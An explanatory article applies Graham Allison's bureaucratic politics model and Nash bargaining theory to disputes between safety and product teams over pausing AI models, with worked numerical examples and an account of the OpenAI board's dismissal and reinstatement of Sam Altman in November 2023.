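# Safety teams against product teams: bureaucratic politics inside AI companies

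## The factions inside an AI company and the bureaucratic politics model

Bureaucratic politics is an approach in political science that explains government actions as the result of bargaining among officials with different stakes and unequal power. Scholars developed it in the 1960s and early 1970s to explain decisions about war and weapons, which earlier writers had mostly explained as if a state were one person with one set of aims. The approach also suits large companies, including those that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, which makes Claude, staff have disagreed since 2023 over when to launch a model, how to divide computing power and whether to stop work that some of them consider dangerous. An analyst who uses the bureaucratic politics model asks who inside the company wanted what and how one of them got it, rather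 than treating the company as a single decision-maker.

### Who trains, tests and sells a model

Research staff design an AI model, choose its data and run the training, in which software adjusts billions of internal numbers over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Their standing depends on how capable the next model is. The product team then turns the model into products customers pay for, such as a chat application, a coding tool or a connection that lets other companies' software use the model. Managers judge the product team by launches, users or revenue.

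The safety team works to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's models. Its staff test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, look for signs that it deceives the people overseeing it, and build filters and monitors against misuse. All these groups answer to a chief executive and a board of directors, who are backed by the investors who pay for the chips.

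A product team can measure its success within days through sign-ups and sales, but a safety team cannot count the accidents its tests prevented. The safety team also has to wait for the research staff to finish a model before examining the final version, and by then the product team may have a launch date. All three groups want the same chips, so safety experiments reduce the computing time available for training and for paying customers. Most employees hold shares or something similar, so a safety researcher who delays a profitable launch personally loses a little money.

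A pause is a decision to stop or delay a model's training, internal use or release. Pausing training leaves research staff and very expensive machines idle. Pausing internal use takes a tool away from engineers who write code with it every day. Pausing a release delays the product team, which may have promised customers a date. In each case, the losses are immediate and measurable in dollars or weeks. The benefit is a lower chance of an uncertain harm, much of which would fall on people outside the company.

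That mismatch is enough to divide reasonable people, though not always along team lines. A faction is a group of people in one company who want the same outcome in a dispute, whichever teams they belong to. For example, a product manager may want to delay a launch for fear of a scandal, while a safety researcher may want to go ahead because they think a less careful rival will otherwise launch first.

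### Allison's three models

The standard statement of the theory is the political scientist Graham Allison's 1969 article *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which he expanded into the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). Allison explained the crisis using three different models. Model I treats a government as a single rational actor that picks whatever option best serves its goals. Model II treats government action as the output of large organisations that follow their standard routines. Model III is the bureaucratic politics model.

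Suppose an AI company releases a model three weeks late. Under Model I, its leaders weighed danger against revenue and decided that a three-week delay was the best tradeoff. Under Model II, the testing procedure takes three weeks and nobody thought of changing it. Under Model III, the head of safety asked for three months, the head of product asked for no delay, and the chief executive chose a date both would accept. A researcher would look for evidence of Model I in the cost estimates, Model II in the testing manual, and Model III in the messages between the two heads.

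Model III starts with the participants, individuals whose jobs determine what they may and must do. A secretary of state advises the president, speaks for the country abroad and defends the State Department at the same time, and a concession made in one role weakens the secretary's standing in another. Participants' personalities, old promises and debts also affect how they act. Allison placed an outer ring of legislators, journalists and interest groups around the central participants. An AI company's outer ring consists of investors, large customers, regulators and reporters.

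Each participant's stakes include a view of what is good for the country, a programme to protect, friends and a career. In Allison's account, officials disagree sincerely about issues that matter, and so feel obliged to fight for what they think is right. This fits AI companies well, because people on both sides of a dispute often believe that the other side's policy will make the world more dangerous.

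A participant's stand, meaning their position on the question being decided, comes from their stakes in it. Deadlines also shape it. Busy people attend to the decision due today, and each sees a different side of it, such as a legal exposure, a missed quarter or an unexplained test result. Allison also observed that people who hesitate lose the chance to influence the outcome, and people who are unsure lose to people who are sure, so participants argue for the favoured side of a 51–49 question as though it were obvious. This puts safety teams at a disadvantage, because an honest safety finding is often a 51–49 judgement.

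A participant's achievements depend on power, which Allison describes as a blend of bargaining advantages (formal authority, expertise, the backing of an institution), the skill and will to use them, and other people's estimate of both. That estimate rises with wins and falls with losses, so participants choose their fights. If a head of safety objects to every launch, for example, colleagues may ignore the most important objection.

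Bargaining runs through action channels, which are the regular procedures for each type of decision. A channel determines who takes part, in what order, who has the last word and who carries out the decision. A launch committee that cannot proceed without the head of safety's signature is a different channel from one that only receives the head of safety's report, even if both committees have the same members.

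Sometimes one faction wins. More often, Allison thought, factions pulling in different directions produce a result that no participant intended. He called this a resultant, the physics term for the net effect of several forces. Mistakes and leftovers from other disputes also shape the result.

### The spy flights of September 1962

Allison studied the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. American spy planes had taken a month to spot the missiles. Holland (2005), in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, used declassified records to work out why.

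On 29 August a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba, the type that had shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. On 9 September another U-2 went down over China. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared that losing one over Cuba would bring condemnation abroad and domestic calls to invade the island. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) relied on the flights, and its director, John McCone, suspected that nuclear missiles were coming, but he was on honeymoon in France.

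On the afternoon of 10 September the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, cancelled the only Cuban flight still approved for that month. About three hours later Bundy, Rusk and the president's brother Robert Kennedy met McCone's deputy, Marshall Carter. Carter, who was bargaining to get a flight back, accepted Rusk's proposal of four short missions instead of one long one. Two would stay over international waters, and two would cross only small parts of central and eastern Cuba.

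Nobody at the meeting chose the delay that followed. The CIA routinely cancelled any flight if forecasters expected more than 25 per cent cloud, the hurricane season had begun, and the programme now needed four spells of clear weather. Missile equipment reached western Cuba on about 17 September, but the government did not identify it until 15 October. When McCone, back in Washington, protested on 4 October, the officials present argued heatedly over whether anyone had limited the flights. There was no written order, but the CIA had stopped proposing flights over the dangerous areas because Rusk and Bundy had made clear that they would refuse them.

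*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner 1972) offers a rival reading, attributing the September restriction to the president's own wishes. Kennedy was telling critics that patience was the right policy on Cuba, and a lost plane would have undermined him. Holland's records partly support this, since they show Bundy and Rusk trying to protect the president, who approved the new schedule the next morning. But the president's wishes explain the caution much better than they explain the five-week gap. Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow against placing offensive missiles in Cuba, so he had good reason to want to know if they were there. The bargain of 10 September explains the weak flight plan, and the CIA's cloud rule, a Model II routine, explains why even that plan ran so late.

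### "Where you stand depends on where you sit"

The best-known claim of Model III is that a person's job predicts the position they take. Allison credited it to Don K. Price, a scholar of public administration, and thought it most reliable for budgets and purchases. In the American dispute over the B-36 bomber in the late 1940s, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble and the secretary of the Air Force praised its range, as their jobs would predict. The equivalent in an AI company would be the yearly contest over chips and new posts, in which one can guess in advance what a head of safety will request.

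The claim does much worse on larger questions. Krasner pointed out that the secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, was far less warlike than the generals in the missile crisis, and that over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967 the secretary of defence favoured diplomacy while the secretary of state sided with the military. Some of the most important advisers in 1962 had no department to defend. Hoyt (2000) reported in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process* that systematic attempts to link officials' posts to their policy positions had failed. Allison himself retreated somewhat in the 1999 edition of the book, where he and the historian Philip Zelikow wrote that an official's job strongly influences their stand but does not determine it.

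A person's position may instead shape what they know. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub studied advice to leaders in international crises and argued that the division of labour makes advisers specialists in different kinds of information. Some report on an adversary's politics, which is hard to assess, and others on its military strength, which is easier. The adviser's role therefore affects both what the leader hears and how certain it sounds. This is only an analogy for an AI company, but a close one. A product team brings user numbers and a rival's launch date, while a safety team brings an estimate of how a model might behave in conditions nobody has seen yet. A chief executive who favours neither team could still find the product team's report more certain.

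In AI companies, it is also hard to tell whether people's jobs shape their positions, because people choose which team to join. Someone who already worries about AI applies to the safety team, so their position may have come before the job. The best evidence would come from people who change teams. If a safety researcher took over a product and within a year was arguing for earlier launches, the new job would be the more likely cause.

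### The firm as a coalition

Allison drew on studies of business as well as government, and the scholars who wrote them had already stopped treating a company as a single decision-maker. In *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* (1962), James March described the executive as a political broker who cannot end conflict by paying everyone to accept an overriding goal. Richard Cyert and March developed the idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers join a coalition in return for payments, some of which are promises about policy.

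The members never fully settle their differences. Each department solves its own part of the problem, and decisions need only be acceptable to the others. Managers attend to conflicting goals one at a time, so this month's priority may contradict last month's without anyone having to reconcile the two. Spare resources, which Cyert and March called slack, limit conflict. They also expected departments with different information to slant what they pass on, partly because they see things differently and partly to influence the decision.

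A safety commitment can work as a policy payment of this kind. Promising computing power for safety research, or tests before every launch, helps a company recruit and keep people who would otherwise not work there. Executives give up little when they make the promise, but it becomes hard to keep later, when chips are short, a competitor has just launched, and the company has to meet several other commitments at the same time.

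Research on why some departments have more power than others at the same level of the hierarchy may explain which side gives way. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), David Hickson and colleagues argued that a unit gains power by coping with an uncertainty that matters to the rest of the organisation, if others cannot easily replace it and its work is so central that everyone would soon be affected if it stopped. A common illustration was the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of French tobacco factories. Almost everything there followed set rules, but the machines broke down unpredictably. Only the maintenance workers could repair them, so they had far more influence than their rank suggested.

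Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik found a similar pattern in their 1974 study of departments at the University of Illinois. Departments that brought in outside grants and contracts had more power, and powerful departments received a larger share of the university's general budget than their teaching load warranted. They concluded more broadly that power goes to whoever supplies what the organisation most depends on.

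In an AI company, the product team brings in revenue, and a few dozen senior researchers have skills that competitors would pay heavily for. A safety team's position is less secure. Its power should grow when the company needs something it can get only through the safety team, such as a regulator's approval, a cautious customer's confidence, or talented researchers' willingness to work there. It should also grow after a public accident and shrink in a year without one. The theory predicts that a safety team will be weak, even if its science is good, when nobody outside the company insists on a test and the product team can launch without one.

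### What the critics say

The most thorough criticism came from Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. They admired the book but thought its logic was loose. They argued that Allison never made clear whether the participants in Model III are fully or imperfectly rational, and that many of his propositions do not follow from his assumptions, so confirming one of them is little evidence for the model. They also thought the model included too many variables to explain even one case well, among them position, personality, past obligations, deadlines and accidents. They would have kept only a few, chiefly outside political support and relations of authority and expertise within the hierarchy.

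They also noticed that people who share a goal may still disagree about how to reach it. In that case it makes sense to argue over the evidence, because persuading a colleague doesn't require giving anything up, as a bargain does. Bargaining makes sense when the goals themselves conflict. Disputes in AI companies are hard to sort this way because people often present preferences as beliefs. An experiment could in principle overturn the belief that "this model is safe enough to release", but it couldn't settle whether "a two per cent chance of a serious incident is worth taking to stay ahead", which is a preference.

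Bendor and Hammond complained that Model III, a theory of politics inside a hierarchy, barely covers what the hierarchy does. They cited Warner Schilling's study of the American defence budget for 1950. Schilling argued that plans to regroup the army, navy and air force by type of war would have changed which quarrels reached the top and which a single commander settled lower down, but would not have ended any of them. Reporting lines have the same effect in companies. If the safety team reports to the head of product, the head of product can settle a dispute over a launch before the chief executive hears of it, whereas if the two report separately, the dispute goes to the chief executive.

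For a contested pause, the most important objection to the model is that presidents can appoint and dismiss their senior officials, so they seem to have little reason to bargain with them. Krasner made this argument most forcefully. A president picks advisers with similar values and decides who gets a hearing, which shapes the action channels everyone else must use. Officials get their own way mainly where the president is not paying attention. In the missile crisis, Kennedy overruled his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft site after it had shot down a U-2. Krasner also objected on moral grounds that if "the machine" made a decision, nobody is to blame for it, which lets leaders avoid responsibility. This applies equally to a chief executive who attributes a launch to "the process".

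Robert Art added in a 1973 critique that senior officials often share a basic outlook, which leaves them little to bargain about. When they do disagree, he wrote in a passage that Bendor and Hammond quote, their disagreement frees the president to choose. Similarly, a chief executive who hears one view from the safety team and another from the product team can adopt either and cite expert support.

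Defenders of the model have answered mainly by narrowing it. Hoyt proposed that it applies only when a group makes the decision, no single member can settle the matter alone, and the central participants disagree. By that standard the Cuban missile crisis was a poor case for Allison to pick, because Kennedy ruled out options personally, missed much of the advisers' debate and then announced the blockade. The model therefore needs better cases. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the 1999 edition still left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

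A second reply is that subordinates can still shape the outcome after the chief has decided. Even Krasner found Allison more convincing on how decisions are carried out than on how they are made. Kennedy ordered the navy to move the blockade line closer to Cuba, but by Allison's reconstruction the ships stayed roughly where they were. Staff at an AI company can likewise carry out an order to pause training or run another month of tests eagerly, slowly or in name only.

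The most useful reply came from the critics Bendor and Hammond, who argued that a chief must bargain mainly when subordinates have powerful outside allies and the chief has too few. Subordinates may also know things the chief does not, but this gives them influence more by letting them shape what the chief hears than through open bargaining.

An AI company differs from the White House on these points. Its chief executive faces no Congress and can reorganise a team quickly, which favours Krasner's view. But a leading AI researcher can resign and join a rival company almost immediately, whereas a secretary of state cannot join a rival government. This outside option, meaning what a participant can do after leaving the bargain, gives some employees leverage over the chief executive beyond their formal authority. Investors, regulators and the press may give other employees a smaller amount. Krasner's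 view is therefore the right starting point for most disputes in these companies, but Model III becomes more useful the more the chief executive needs people who could leave or get a hearing outside the company.

### Four questions for every case

Bendor and Hammond's advice to keep only a few variables suggests a short list of questions for any dispute over a pause.

1. Who took part? The answer should name people and their positions, and also anyone whom the action channel left out or let in late. McCone's absence on 10 September 1962 mattered as much as Rusk's presence.

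2. What did each side stand to lose? This covers the launch or the safeguard itself and also the conflict cost, meaning what a faction loses if the dispute ends in an open break, with resignations, dismissals or public accusations. A faction that can bear a break more easily can hold out longer.

3. What was the default? The default is what happens if the factions do not agree: the launch goes ahead, or it waits. Bundy moved it by cancelling a flight before the meeting began, and Carter then had to give something up to get any flights at all. A safety team that must persuade others to stop a launch is in Carter's position, and one whose consent the launch requires is in Bundy's.

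4. Who had the last word? The company's rules give one answer and events may give another. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove its chief executive, used it in November 2023, and took him back within days.

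## How bargaining settles a disputed pause, with worked numbers

A small mathematical model can show how much the length of a pause depends on the default, on who has the last word and on how badly an open break would hurt each faction. It also guards against the loose logic that Bendor and Hammond criticised, because the analyst has to state every assumption to do the arithmetic.

Suppose an AI company has finished training a model and the product faction wants to release it now. The safety faction wants to pause the release for 12 weeks to run more tests. The two sides can agree on any pause of t weeks, from 0 to 12. The numbers below are illustrations, since nobody has measured what a week's delay or a mass resignation is worth to either side.

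### Nash's solution

Economists long believed that theory alone could not predict where two bargainers would settle, because the outcome depended on a vague quality called bargaining ability. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, credit the mathematician John Nash with breaking from that tradition. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Each measures an agreement by their gain, which is how much better off they are with it than with no agreement.

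Nash set three conditions. The bargainers never settle for one agreement if another would make both better off. If they would choose an agreement from a long list of options, they would also choose it from a shorter version of the list that still includes it. If their positions are alike, they gain equally. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all three conditions is to choose the agreement with the largest product of the two bargainers' gains.

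Multiplying the two sides' gains favors even deals over lopsided ones. A deal with gains of 9 and 1 scores 9, while one with gains of 5 and 5 scores 25. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's invented scale, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a score of 60, and no other swap scores higher. Nash showed that if they could also pay each other, each would end up with the same profit. A pause works like money in this respect, because every week that one faction wins is a week that the other gives up.

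Factions in a launch meeting haggle instead of multiplying their gains, but haggling can lead to the same result. Binmore and colleagues describe a model in which two people take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small risk that the talks will collapse. The smaller that risk, the closer their agreement comes to Nash's solution.

### The pause under each default

Each week of pause is worth +1 to the safety faction and −1 to the product faction. If the talks fail, an open break is worth −a to the safety faction and −b to the product faction. Both a and b are measured in weeks of pause, so if b is 8, the product faction would find a break as bad as an eight-week pause. Nobody has to compare how strongly the two factions feel, because doubling all of one side's payoffs leaves Nash's result unchanged.

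Take first a company where the launch goes ahead unless the factions agree otherwise.

1. If they agree on t weeks, the safety faction gets t and the product faction gets −t.
2. If they do not agree, the company launches on time and the break follows. The safety faction gets −a and the product faction gets −b.
3. The safety faction's gain from agreeing is therefore t + a, and the product faction's is b − t.
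4. Nash's rule picks the t that makes (t + a) × (b − t) as large as possible.
5. The two gains always add up to a + b, however long the pause. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so t + a = b − t.
6. Rearranging gives 2t = b − a, or **t = (b − a)/2**.

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 12, the pause is 0 or 12 weeks.

With a = 2 and b = 8, the pause is three weeks. Avoiding the break saves the safety faction 2 and the product faction 8. The pause adds 3 to the safety faction's gain and takes 3 from the product faction's, so each gains 5. Multiplying their gains gives 25, compared with 24 for a pause of either two or four weeks.

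Now suppose the release waits unless the factions agree to launch. Without agreement, both the full 12-week pause and the break happen, so the safety faction gets 12 − a and the product faction gets −12 − b. The same steps give **t = 12 − (a − b)/2**. With a = 2 and b = 8, the formula gives 15, which is above the 12-week maximum, so the pause lasts 12 weeks.

The safety faction is weaker if a = 6 and b = 2, perhaps because its members would struggle to find similar work and the company could soon replace them. Under a launch default, the formula gives −2, so there is no pause. Under a waiting default, the pause is 10 weeks. The product faction shortens the wait by two weeks because the safety faction would lose more from a break.

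Changing the default adds 12 weeks to the formula's result, while adding one to b, or taking one off a, adds only half a week. To get the same effect without changing the default, the safety faction would have to widen the gap between b and a by 24. A safety team with limited influence should therefore use it on the action channel for launches before any single launch.

### Who makes the final offer

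In many organisations only one side drafts the plan, and the other can only accept or refuse it. The worse the result of refusing is for the side that votes, the more the proposer can ask for. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied this arrangement in public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In Oregon, school boards proposed a budget and local people voted on it. If voters refused, spending fell back to an amount set by law and based on the district's spending in 1916. In many districts that amount was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low fall-back would have larger budgets, because voters would accept more spending than they wanted rather than leave schools with almost no money.

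Suppose a = 2, b = 8, the default is to launch, and the safety faction makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer on the pause. It can ask for 8 weeks, because the product faction would lose just as much by refusing. If the product faction makes the offer instead, it can propose no pause. The safety faction would accept, because refusing would lead to the same launch plus a break.

| Costs of a break | Default | Bargained pause | Safety faction makes the final offer | Product faction makes the final offer |
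|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 8 | Launch | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 0 weeks |
| a = 2, b = 8 | Wait | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |
| a = 6, b = 2 | Launch | 0 weeks | 2 weeks | 0 weeks |
| a = 6, b = 2 | Wait | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |

Unless the limit of 0 or 12 weeks applies, the two final offers are a + b weeks apart, and the bargained pause is halfway between them. So the more the two sides dread a breakdown in talks, the more a side gains by making the final offer.

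A final offer also works only if the side making it would refuse a counter-offer. Romer and Rosenthal modelled a single vote with no second proposal, but a head of safety who demands eight weeks "or I resign" may be offered three, and would probably accept because three weeks is better than breaking off talks. As Binmore and colleagues put it, the other side can dismiss such a threat as bombast unless carrying it out would serve the person making it. A product team that has publicly promised customers a date is better placed to refuse further talks.

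### What raises or lowers the cost of a break

The formula depends only on the difference between b and a, so a threat helps the faction making it only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than that faction. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats. Each bargainer first commits to what they will do if the talks fail, and the two threats together determine the outcome if they don't agree. Suppose the safety faction, starting from a = 2, b = 8 and a launch default, threatens to publish its objections. If publication would add 1 to a and 5 to b, the pause grows from three weeks to five. If it would add 5 to a and 1 to b, the pause shrinks to one week.

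This is why a lone resignation is a weak threat. A researcher who leaves gives up a salary and any influence over the next decision, and the company can usually cover one person's work. If forty leave together, each gives up roughly the same, but the company may have nobody left to run the tests its customers expect. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI. Two current employees publicly confirmed some of his claims. Their support made the warning harder to dismiss, but Anthropic had still lost only one person's work.

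Fear of punishment raises *a*. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and that fear of it was a deterrent in over 40 per cent of cases. The sample includes only people who spoke up, so it probably understates how often fear keeps people quiet.

In Binmore and colleagues' bargaining model, an outside option, such as a job offer elsewhere, has no effect unless it is better than what the bargain already provides. They distinguish this option from a breakdown that neither side chooses. If safety researchers value jobs elsewhere as much as a one-week pause, their threat to leave is not credible, because they are already getting three weeks. If they value the jobs as much as a five-week pause, the product faction must concede five weeks to keep them. Binmore and colleagues warn that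 small changes in the rules, such as when a bargainer may leave, can alter the result.

Research staff who oppose a pause have outside options too, and theirs may be better. The online essay *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a company will avoid pausing if it expects its best researchers to join a rival that is still training models. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.) If those researchers would leave over any pause longer than two weeks, and the company cannot do without them, the three-week bargain shrinks to two. The essay suggests giving staff early warning, other projects or paid leave. A reader added that companies should pay them mainly in money, because a long pause would reduce the value of a share in future profits. The essay admits to very little knowledge of how these companies work inside, so it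 is better as an argument than as evidence. But it points to a real difficulty for safety teams, since OpenAI staff's threat to leave in 2023 showed that employees can threaten to resign together to oppose caution as well as to support it.

Employees can also act collectively without making a threat. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), both companies endorsed the letter, which did not ask anyone to pause now. Signing was therefore fairly safe for employees but put little pressure on their employers.

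The statement could still lengthen pauses by weakening competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. If rivals had to pause too, a week's delay might hurt the product faction half as much. A break that was as bad as an 8-week pause would then be as bad as a 16-week one, and the agreed pause under a launch default would lengthen from three weeks to seven. If a rival's launch instead doubled the harm from each week of delay, b would fall to 4 and the agreed pause to one week.

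Public incidents can change both a and b at once. After an accident, journalists and customers are more likely to believe a safety researcher who resigns in protest, which helps the researcher and hurts the company. If a falls from 6 to 3 and b rises from 2 to 9, a safety faction that could get no pause under a launch default can now get three weeks. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) connected the July statement with a security incident at OpenAI. An alarming disclosure may also shift the default from launching to waiting, if it leads to a requirement for outside approval. Axios reported that the Trump administration became a gatekeeper after Anthropic announced in April that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software.

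The length of the pause depends on what outsiders can learn. Suppose half of b, or 4 out of 8, comes from the risk that worrying test results will become public. An effective confidentiality agreement removes that half and cuts the pause from three weeks to one. If the agreement also exposes researchers to a lawsuit and raises a to 4, there is no pause. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves with outside reviewers for fear of breaking such agreements. It recommends anonymous reporting, private interviews and clear instructions about what staff may share.

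### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, every week of pause has the same value, but some tests are useless until they finish. Suppose the safety faction's test takes six weeks and any shorter pause is worth nothing to it. With a = 2, b = 8 and a launch default, pauses of zero and six weeks both score 16. Under Nash's theory, the factions would toss a coin to choose between the two, which scores 25. A company is very unlikely to settle a launch this way. The product faction's losses can be uneven too, if a one-week delay means missing a major customer's deadline.

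The assumption of shared information also implies that the break never happens, because both factions can see that it would be wasteful and always agree first. In reality, some people resign and companies dismiss others. One reason is that each side has to guess the other's costs. If a is 2 but the product faction believes it is 8, the product faction expects no pause while the safety faction holds out for three weeks. Each may think the other is bluffing until it is too late. Binmore and colleagues noted that theorists were increasingly explaining failed negotiations between rational people this way.

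Factions are also less united than the model assumes. If managers persuade half the safety researchers to stay, b might fall from 8 to 4 and the pause from three weeks to one. This gives managers a reason to deal with discontented researchers one at a time, perhaps by offering each a promotion or a new project. One side may also be more skilled or patient than the other. If the product faction could take 70 per cent of the 10 that the two sides together save by avoiding a break, the safety faction's gain would fall from 5 to 3 and the pause from three weeks to one.

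The model's most serious omission is a chief executive with their own aims. Adding the chief executive as a third bargainer does not fix this, because Nash-style results often fail to hold with more than two people. Binmore and colleagues give an example in which three fairly patient people take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and any division can be a stable outcome. If the chief executive can decide alone, as Krasner thought presidents could, the factions have to persuade more than bargain. The costs a and b then matter mainly through how much the chief executive worries about them. The two-faction model works best when the chief executive mostly shares one faction's aims or wants above all to avoid a break.

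### Five predictions for the cases

The values of a and b will be unknown in real disputes, so the model's exact numbers cannot be tested, but it does predict which way outcomes should lean.

1. **The default favours its side.** Where launches go ahead unless someone stops them, pauses should be rare and short. Where a launch needs the safety team's consent, they should be longer. A safety team that regularly won long pauses under a launch default, with no credible threat behind it, would count against the model.

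2. **Threats to leave work only when they are collective and costly to the company.** A single resignation may attract press coverage but should rarely change a launch date. A mass threat should work quickly, often before anyone has left, and it should work equally well for a faction that opposes a pause.

3. **Compromise takes the form of short or partial pauses.** Under a launch default, the agreed pause is never longer than half of b. A full 12 weeks would require a break to cost the product faction at least 24 weeks more than it costs the safety faction. The factions may instead restrict internal use while training continues, or release the model to a few customers. The economist Rasmusen offers a simple reason why bargainers tend to share: whoever has the larger share loses more if the talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough.

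4. **Visible incidents strengthen the case for stopping.** Pauses should follow public accidents more often than equally worrying test results that only insiders have seen. If private results led to pauses just as often, the chief executive would probably be responding to the danger itself, which fits Allison's Model I better.

5. **Control of information is worth fighting over.** Factions should argue about who may speak to the board, outside evaluators and journalists, even when no launch is imminent. Companies should also punish staff more severely for taking a concern outside than for raising the same concern in a meeting.

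## The OpenAI board removes its chief executive and loses, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were giving up their seats. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they lost because nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, its main investor, offered them jobs.

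### The board's powers and its six seats

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. Its founders later found donations would not pay for the computing power they needed, so in 2019 they set up a for-profit company under the non-profit, with one board governing both. Microsoft and the other investors had no seats on the board, and the non-profit had no shareholders who could vote the directors out. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published during the crisis, pointed out that the charter allowed the board to halt the company's attempt to build AGI.

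On paper, the directors could order any kind of pause and replace a chief executive who resisted it. When a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, came to trial in 2026, his lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer testified that selecting and judging the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a non-profit board, and that the board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

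OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Three directors had left earlier in the year, and the board had not replaced them. Removing Altman therefore took four votes instead of the five needed on a board of nine, and the independent directors needed only Sutskever to join them.

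*OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, written by governance scholars for INSEAD Knowledge, argues that the founders had set this board up to fail. The board had little experience of dealing with a partner as large as Microsoft, and it included three founders who were drifting apart. The article argues that outside directors in that position should make the founders settle their differences or leave, rather than take sides.

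### How Sutskever and the independent directors reached four votes

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* gives the most detailed account of how the majority formed. Lawyers for Musk and for OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, before trial.

Sutskever told them he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removal was not feasible until the departures of 2023 left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the trial in May 2026 he confirmed that he had discussed the idea "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

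Sutskever then approached Toner, though they had not had much contact that year. The four directors held weeks of discussions, which Farrow and Marantz call furtive in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026). The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots.

On the first page of a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He sent both as disappearing messages and kept them from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman.

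Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and so did many of the stories. Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote, again relying on Murati, that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. He did not check this with Brockman. "It didn't occur to me," he told the lawyers. He named colleagues in the memo whom the directors might want to speak to, but did not recall discussing this with the directors.

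Two years later Sutskever described second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". He also said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. But he had not reversed his opinion of Altman. When a lawyer asked about one of the disputed episodes, he said he had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters, but had learned no new facts that changed his view.

Murati had no vote, but she influenced this decision more than some directors did, because she chose much of what the board read. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). Relying on one main source is risky for a board, because if that person keeps quiet or changes sides, the directors have little evidence left to show anyone.

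The directors had two reasons to hurry. A proper inquiry would have meant interviewing executives, and one of them would probably have told Altman. Their majority was also fragile. That autumn, Altman and Sutskever had discussed asking Toner to leave the board. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the six votes would have split three to three.

### From the dismissal to the return

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day the board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman, whom the directors had removed from the board but not from his job, resigned that afternoon, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported.

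On Saturday, the explanations for the firing began to differ. Sutskever suggested at a staff meeting that the board had acted to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity, which some employees took as a complaint that the company was moving too fast. Lightcap then told staff that the decision came from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or the company's safety practices. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

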